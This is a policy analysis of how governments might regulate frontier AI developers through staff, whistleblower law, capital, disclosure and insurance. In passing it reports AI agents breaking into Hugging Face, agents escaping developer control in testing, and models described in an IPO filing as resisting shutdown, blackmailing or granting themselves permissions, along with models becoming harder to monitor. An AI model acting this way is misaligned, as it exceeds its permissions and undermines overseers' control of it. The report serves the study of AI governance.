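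People had been moving between the laboratories for some time. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, hired 20 OpenAI staff for her start-up, Thinking Machines. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines in January 2026, rejoined OpenAI, and had left again by June.

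None of these people moved because of a regulation, so the figures can't show how many would, but they show how easily researchers find another frontier job. In Zeki's data, 60% of those leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If a rule drove researchers out of one laboratory and they made the same choices, most would join those three competitors. A restriction on staff therefore has to cover every developer within the government's reach, and some people may still go abroad.

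### Visas and the sharing of knowledge

A government can refuse a researcher a visa, or grant one that is valid only for a particular employer. Such restrictions would quickly hurt American developers. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

But the work may move abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) found that American multinationals short of H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. An American regulator would have less access to research done there.

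American courts give the government wide discretion over who enters the country, although foreign researchers already living there have rights to free speech and due process. Visa rules can also make foreign workers less willing than citizens to report an employer, because an H-1B worker who loses a job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. For a safety regulator, visas are more useful as an incentive than as a restriction. For example, the government could quickly admit evaluators to work for a government testing body.

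Export law can restrict what researchers tell each other. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the employer may need a licence. The law exempts published information and most basic research. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 also exempted deemed exports from their main new licensing requirements, probably because American technology companies employ so many Chinese engineers.

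The 2022 controls restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China, and within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A similar rule for AI research would be much harder to enforce, because servicing a lithography machine involves dealing with a known factory, whereas an AI researcher can explain an algorithm in a short message.

It would also restrict speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that export rules on encryption software violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before a final decision, so the question remains open. Controls on stolen weights or a company's secret training methods would probably be easier to defend than controls on scientific papers.

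### Travel limits, non-competes and licences

China has gone further than any of this. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Beijing had long restricted travel by academics and executives of state-owned companies, but Fortune (2026) describes the focus on AI and the reach into private firms as new. In March 2025, Beijing had reportedly only advised AI executives against visiting the US, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

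The reports rely on anonymous sources and don't show how many people the limits affect or whether fewer have emigrated. A passport hold can keep someone in the country more directly than any other restriction on staff. It may also persuade Chinese researchers already abroad not to return, and it makes meetings with foreign safety researchers harder.

A democracy could not easily copy this policy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, with narrow exceptions. In 1964 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of Communist organisations. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* recommends that Western countries keep researchers through better funding and a sense of civic purpose, alongside carefully designed security safeguards.

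Non-compete clauses bar a former employee from joining a rival for a set period. DeepMind was reportedly enforcing clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers in 2025, while still paying their salaries. A government could try to slow the spread of a new training method by making such clauses easier to enforce, though the effect would probably be modest. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the state's inventors then changed jobs about 8% less than the trend in comparable states would have predicted.

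California refuses to enforce almost all non-competes, to protect people's freedom to choose their work. That freedom also has some value for safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. A one-year non-compete would have made it harder for him to leave in protest and kept him out of safety research at a competitor for that year.

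Professional licensing would require certain AI staff to qualify and let a board suspend them for misconduct, as with doctors. An engineer with a professional duty to refuse unsafe work might find it easier to say no to a manager. Experience with software is discouraging, though. The American body that sets engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years.

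Licensing can also silence outsiders. Oregon fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights and called himself an engineer without a state licence. A federal court ruled in 2018 that the state had violated his right to free speech. Licensing a few positions would be safer than licensing a whole field. British banks need regulators' approval to appoint their most senior managers, and regulators can hold those managers personally responsible for failures. A similar rule could cover whoever authorises the internal use of a new frontier model.

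### What staff letters have achieved

Staff can also put pressure on their employers without a regulator's help. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. The protest changed one company's behaviour for several years, but it didn't stop the military from getting the technology.

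The OpenAI letter of November 2023 was much more forceful. After the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The staff succeeded because nearly all of them took part, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and their employer could give them what they wanted.

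Regulators can't assume that organised staff will support them. The staff's success in bringing Altman back did nothing for outside oversight. The directors they defeated had a legal duty to supervise the company for its charitable purpose, and the staff also had a financial interest in his return, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

"Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing it down. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that GitHub user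 akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. By September the total was above 1,300 (Fortune, 2026).

A count by Andrew Trask, which the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces, compares the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
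| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The LinkedIn totals are approximate and include sales and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. The signatories were also unusually senior, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day.

That support made the letter prominent but limited its force as a protest, because it put little pressure on a chief executive who had signed it. The letter asked Washington to act, but did not call for an immediate slowdown or threaten any consequences if Washington refused. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, criticised it for understating the danger. Thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its vague wording allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

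The letter gave developers a word for slowing down, "pacing", that they were willing to use. Dario Amodei's September essay took it up, and Altman agreed with it. The training pauses that followed are harder to credit to the letter. Fortune describes them as partly a response to it, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. The letter created no binding duty, and it could not remove the competition that its signatories said kept each company from slowing down alone.

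### Protecting people who report

Staff may know about a danger long before a regulator does, but telling anyone can cost them a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal.

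California's SB 53 partly closes that gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a misleading safety statement or an unreported incident. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Since August 2026, the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people in AI companies who report violations of the AI Act.

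| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees under California law | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work |
| What they can report | Violations; for some staff, catastrophic dangers | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |

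SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident of certain kinds, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. An employee who noticed a dangerous fault would have to guess whether it met that definition, and so whether the law protected them. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts were broader.

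The state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliating, which would not deter a company the size of OpenAI. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, and a court can award damages and legal fees. SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent protected reports. The largest developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell the board about reports every quarter.

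It is hard to know whether anyone has used these protections, because the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public-records requests. The best-known cases fall outside them. In February 2026 an outside watchdog, not an employee, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026, but the company had dismissed him the previous September, before SB 53 took effect. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* discusses his case under California's older whistleblower law.

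California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 under unfair-competition and nuisance law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If this is true, even a regulator with formal powers may need employees to tell it which records to request.

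A dispute at OpenAI suggests another gap in the law. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he and Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them over their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had mishandled sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email, which she attributed to permissions left over from earlier work.

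Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the researchers' version is accurate, SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure made only to METR, because the law doesn't list nonprofit evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell. This gap matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, because evaluators will learn little if staff are afraid to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had already frightened former colleagues. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list and protect the evaluators as well.

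The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover independent contractors and former employees of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Whether automation weakens the lever

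A threat to resign matters less if software can do the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Coding is only part of research, so in September Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads": 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

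OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

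One outside check was less encouraging for the developers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the study suggests that running experiments is easier to automate than interpreting the results.

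For now, automation probably makes junior staff easier to replace and senior staff more valuable. If everyone supervising the research Claude does at Anthropic resigned, that research would stop too, at least under the company's own definition. But Claude's share of the research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and by 2028 a few dozen people might be able to run a project that now needs hundreds. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on staff having the same bargaining power then.

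The regulator would then lose sources of information as well. A researcher who sees a dangerous result can call the attorney general, but fewer people would be reading the results. Investigators could examine the agents' written reasoning instead, though it may become a less reliable source. Before his dismissal, Korbak had been working out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor this way. A regulator should secure access to agents' records now, while developers still employ enough people who can explain them.

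## Using capital: investment, spending and disclosure

A developer that replaces researchers with AI agents still has to pay for the chips the agents run on. Its spending or revenue can determine whether a rule applies to it, and its funders can attach conditions to their money. Spending is a good basis for deciding which developers a rule covers, but conditions on funding have become less effective because OpenAI and Anthropic now earn much more of their own money.

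### Where the money comes from

Unlike Google and Meta, which have advertising profits, OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money from others, including companies that sell them chips and computing. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In April, Anthropic in turn agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

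Private and sovereign funds have provided more. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025. MGX of Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Companies that build data centres rely more on lenders. In October 2025 Meta set up a $27 billion joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm, to build a data centre in Louisiana, largely with borrowed money.

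Anthropic's public offering then raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company was seeking no more than $20 billion from private investors, down from $30 billion in September, because they had shown less interest than it expected.

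Revenue is growing fastest of all. Anthropic's was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter alone (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*), and most of it now comes from businesses.

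### Why revenue weakens pressure through investors

Suppose a regulator could stop everyone from giving a developer new money. The developer could carry on until its cash ran out. If *K* is its cash, *S* its yearly spending and *R* its yearly revenue, and it spends more than it earns, it can last *T* years:

T = K / (S − R)

The table shows how this changes for a developer that has $100 billion in cash and spends $80 billion a year.

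| Yearly revenue ($ billion) | Years until the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 10 |
| 80 or more | No limit |

Anthropic is close to the bottom of this table. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is misleading here because most of it is a non-cash charge on convertible notes. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

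The share sales then brought in about $105 billion more. Even if it earned nothing, Anthropic could pay more than three times the $69.8 billion it owes over twelve months under purchase and lease commitments. These commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would need outside money again, and investors could regain some influence.

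Shareholders can't easily change Anthropic's policy either. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors. A pension fund worried about safety could sell its shares, but the sale wouldn't take any cash from Anthropic.

Financial independence can help safety as well as hinder regulators. When the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to "business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reported that the company had delayed training its next model and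 asked for mandatory checks on AI. A company with three years of cash can afford such a delay, but it can also ignore an official who has no legal power over it.

### Identifying developers by research spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure as an illustration and say that a law could count only spending on compute.

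Their first example against model-based triggers is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models. It was almost certainly trained with too little compute to be covered by SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have applied regardless of the model's size.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security systems. It might have one model that is a very capable agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a less capable one that knows more. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two might be dangerous when they work together. A rule that applies to companies can require good security and supervision across the whole business.

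Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking. Officials approve each drug because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their models and the systems around them.

An entity-based law would also simplify reporting. A law that requires a report for every "new model" has to define how much fine-tuning makes an old model new. Under an entity-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, with extra reports before especially risky decisions. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. They could range from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

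### Revenue tests, accounting and small developers

Under California's SB 53, a developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has the heaviest duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models.

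The choice between revenue and research spending changes which companies a rule covers, as four hypothetical developers show.

| Developer | Large developer under SB 53 | Over $1 billion of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| No sales; $2 billion of research spending; one model above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes |
| $5 billion revenue; $3 billion of research spending; all models below 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes |
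| $5 billion revenue; $400 million of research spending; one model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No |
| No sales; $50 million of research spending; one small model with dangerous biological skills | No | No |

Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. SB 53 would require such a company to report serious incidents once it had trained a large enough model, but not to publish a safety framework. A revenue test delays the strictest duties until the year after a developer's revenue passes the threshold, so it is poorly suited to dangers that arise before release.

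Revenue is harder to disguise because auditors already check it, but accounting rules leave some room to report a lower figure. Suppose customers pay $700 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 30%. Depending on the terms of the contract, the developer might record the full $700 million or only its $490 million share, which is below California's threshold.

Research spending is easier to manipulate. Developers use the same chips for research and for customers, so a company with a $1.5 billion compute bill could get below $1 billion by attributing 40% of it to customers. It might also pay for computing with shares, or get a discount from a cloud company that invests in it. A regulator could limit this by counting all AI compute at market prices, including compute for customers, although that would also cover some companies that mainly run other developers' models.

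A developer could also split its research between two subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law, for example in banking and labour, already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. These arguments are convincing for OpenAI, but less so for a group of separately owned start-ups that share their research.

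They take the problem of small developers more seriously. They accept that entity-based regulation would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good answer. Capabilities could spread quickly. At the rates of hardware and algorithmic improvement that Gundlach and colleagues use, the cost of training a model to a given level falls almost fourfold a year, so a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $65 million in two years.

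A spending threshold therefore becomes less effective over time, much as a compute threshold does, if it is meant to catch every dangerous model. It stays useful longer if it is meant for supervising the companies at the frontier, whose spending will probably stay far above $1 billion. The best trigger for supervising those companies would be passing either a compute or a spending threshold, which would cover the first three companies in the table. To cover the fourth, officials would have to designate a model based on what it can do.

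### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Competition authorities can block a merger or attach conditions to it. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained various combinations of equity, revenue shares, and rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff worried that these deals could limit other companies' access to computing and engineers, make it costly for developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

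Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached formal decisions on five deals and blocked none of them.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Outside merger law, May 2024 | Microsoft gained too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but approved, September 2024 | Little effect on competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger law, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
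| Alphabet and Anthropic | Outside merger law, November 2024 | Alphabet gained too little influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger law, March 2025 | Microsoft already had influence and had not gained control |

The Inflection decision has the widest implications. Microsoft had hired almost all of the company's staff and licensed its technology without buying it, and the authority decided that this could count as a merger. Officials elsewhere could use the same reasoning to review deals in which a large company hires a start-up's team.

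Merger law would still be a poor way to impose safety rules. Officials have to show harm to competition, so a developer's weak security wouldn't be grounds for blocking an investment. Companies can also design investments to avoid review. American merger notification rules apply to voting shares, and Anthropic has created a class of non-voting shares held mainly by its "strategic business partners". An authority that wants to know who influences a developer should ask about computing contracts and information rights as well as voting rights.

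### Screening investment across borders

Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury about deals involving models above 10²³ FLOP. The rules therefore restrict capital, using training compute to determine which deals they cover. In December 2025, Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis, extended it to more countries and technologies, and gave the Treasury until about March 2027 to write new rules.

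Like chip controls, these rules are meant to limit a rival's resources, but they probably hurt Chinese developers less than chip controls do. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that he was short of chips, not money, and Chinese developers can also raise funds at home. The restrictions also cut off the advice and contacts that American investors sometimes provide.

Investment into the US goes through a different process, in which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can impose conditions on a sovereign fund that wants influence over an American developer or access to its sensitive technology. For example, it can deny the fund a board seat. These conditions protect the developer from the foreign investor, but they don't cover how to train models safely.

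### What a share offering reveals

Before selling shares to the public, a company must tell investors about anything that could significantly affect its value. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's filing of 26 October devoted 93 pages to risks, including models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that the filing also describes models giving themselves permissions they had not been granted.

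The warnings didn't put investors off. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but got $83, and buyers reportedly wanted six times as many as it was selling. Companies have good reason to list every risk, because a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that nobody told them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal company.

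A regulator may learn more from the filing's details about money and suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. The filing also discloses that checks on customers vary depending on how they get access to Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Officials could use these differences to decide which sales channel to inspect first.

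As a listed company, Anthropic will have to publish financial reports every quarter and can be liable for misleading investors. But securities law protects investors, not people a model might hurt. If an accident did $1 billion of damage to others, the damage would equal less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the offering price. Investors might still consider the accident important, but harm to outsiders would not by itself make it important under the law. Public companies must also report a cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of judging it material. That rule wouldn't clearly apply if their AI agents attacked someone else, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

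OpenAI can avoid most of these duties for now by staying private. In September Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and the company now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027. A safety regulator that relied on securities filings would have detailed information about Anthropic but much less about OpenAI, so it would do better to require the same safety reports from both.

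### The FTC's consumer-protection probe

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from the agency's study of cloud partnerships because the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers rather than competition.

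On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for information. It wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Other companies were due to receive demands later. The FTC has not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of a violation.

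The legal question is whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The FTC would have a fairly familiar case if a developer advertised a safeguard it knew didn't work. Consumer law applies less clearly to an agent that attacks another business during a private test. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that investigations can lead to civil penalties, though the agency can usually seek these only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule.

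A settlement could matter more than a fine because FTC orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. A company that breaks one also risks a much larger penalty. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. A similar order on AI safeguards would give the FTC continuing power over a developer even after it no longer needed investors.

### Insurers and lenders

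An insurer can refuse to cover a developer until the developer improves its safeguards. Insurers already test AI systems before covering them, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes as a de facto audit. An insurer that keeps testing a system while the policy lasts would be what Kraakman calls a chaperone. It would be risking its own money if it tested carelessly.

Current policies are too small to give insurers much influence over the largest developers. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Anthropic agreed to pay 30 times that in a single copyright settlement, which its insurance didn't fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In its IPO filing, Anthropic concedes that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a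 catastrophic accident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

Many insurers are leaving the market instead of setting conditions. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited by the law firm Hunton. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that remove cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. These exclusions may make ordinary businesses more careful about using AI, but an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) recommends that the US government help build a market for AI insurance.

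A legislature could make insurance compulsory. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of cover for each site and share the cost of a larger accident at any site. A similar rule for AI would give insurers more influence, but only if enough of them were willing to sell policies. Otherwise, the rule would effectively ban frontier development, and legislators who want a ban should adopt it openly.

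Lenders have less reason to check safety because they care whether a borrower can repay, and a dangerous developer might still be profitable enough to do so. Anthropic warns in its filing that slower growth could increase its risk of defaulting under financing agreements. Lenders would then gain influence over it when it was short of money for safety work. Lenders could still require a data-centre owner to maintain insurance and obey the law, so disobeying a regulator's orders could also breach the loan terms.

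### Operation Choke Point

The US government has already tried to control companies through the banks they relied on. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point to stop fraudulent merchants and lenders from taking money from people's accounts. Such companies often reached the banking system through payment processors, so officials reasoned that stopping a few banks from serving them would be quicker than suing each merchant.

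The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. It relied on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a federally insured bank, and argued that a bank could be liable for a fraud that harmed the bank itself. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina settled for $1.2 million in January 2014. According to the government, the bank had let a processor move about $2.4 billion for merchants, some of them fraudulent, even though customers or their banks had reversed more than 30% of some merchants' withdrawals, compared with a normal rate of one or two per cent. Two more banks settled in 2015.

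These cases support the operation's defenders, because the banks had evidence about particular merchants and kept collecting fees. The trouble came from pressure on whole categories of business. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of about 30 types of merchant associated with high risk, which put firearms dealers, coin dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Banks that read the list while the Justice Department was sending subpoenas had good reason to drop lawful customers.

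In 2014, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee accused the department of trying to destroy legal businesses. They published internal documents in which officials recognised that banks might be abandoning legitimate lenders but did not think this should change their plans. Emails from FDIC staff showed strong personal dislike of payday lending. The FDIC withdrew its list that July. In January 2015 it told banks to judge customers individually and told its own staff to put any recommendation to close an account in writing.

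Internal reviews in 2015 were less critical of the officials. The Justice Department's ethics office found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders, and the FDIC's inspector general concluded that the FDIC had played only an inconsequential part in the operation. But he also found that some FDIC staff had discouraged banks from dealing with payday lenders. The critics were right about the effect of this pressure on some banks, even if no one had planned to close a lawful industry.

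The operation may have had little effect on the targeted industries as a whole. In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Sachdeva and colleagues found that affected banks cut their lending to firms in these industries, but that most firms replaced the credit at other banks on similar terms. The firms' performance and investment didn't change. The study covers loans, so it doesn't rule out an effect on fraudulent merchants' access to payments. In August 2017 the Justice Department told Congress that the operation was over and would not be repeated.

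A regulator would now find it harder to repeat this with AI developers. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance, so that they couldn't press a bank to drop a customer just because it was unpopular. Insurers also have some protection from such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a gun-rights group to sue a New York official for allegedly pushing insurers to abandon it because of its views.

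Legislation could make banks or insurers refuse to serve a developer that had broken a published safety rule. A regulator would have to identify the violation, issue a written order and let the developer appeal. The order would have to bind every comparable lender or insurer so that the developer couldn't switch to another. Even then, Anthropic could pay for years of computing from its own cash, so an order against the richest developers would need to cover payments from customers as well as new loans.

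## Using public trust: disclosure, reputation and local consent

Anthropic has enough cash to operate for years without new investors, but in the long run it needs customers to buy its products and communities to accept the data centres it uses. Both are more likely to refuse if they distrust the company. A regulator can influence that trust by publishing what it knows about the company, which takes much less legal power than cutting off its chips or money. The results are hard to predict, because many people keep using products they distrust, and people who oppose a data centre may care more about their electricity bills than about AI safety.

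### Trust in AI, in developers and in the regulator

Someone can think AI is bad for society, trust Anthropic more than OpenAI, and doubt that the government could supervise either. General distrust of AI helps politicians pass laws. Distrust of one developer can send its customers to a competitor. Distrust of a regulator makes its warnings and approvals less useful.

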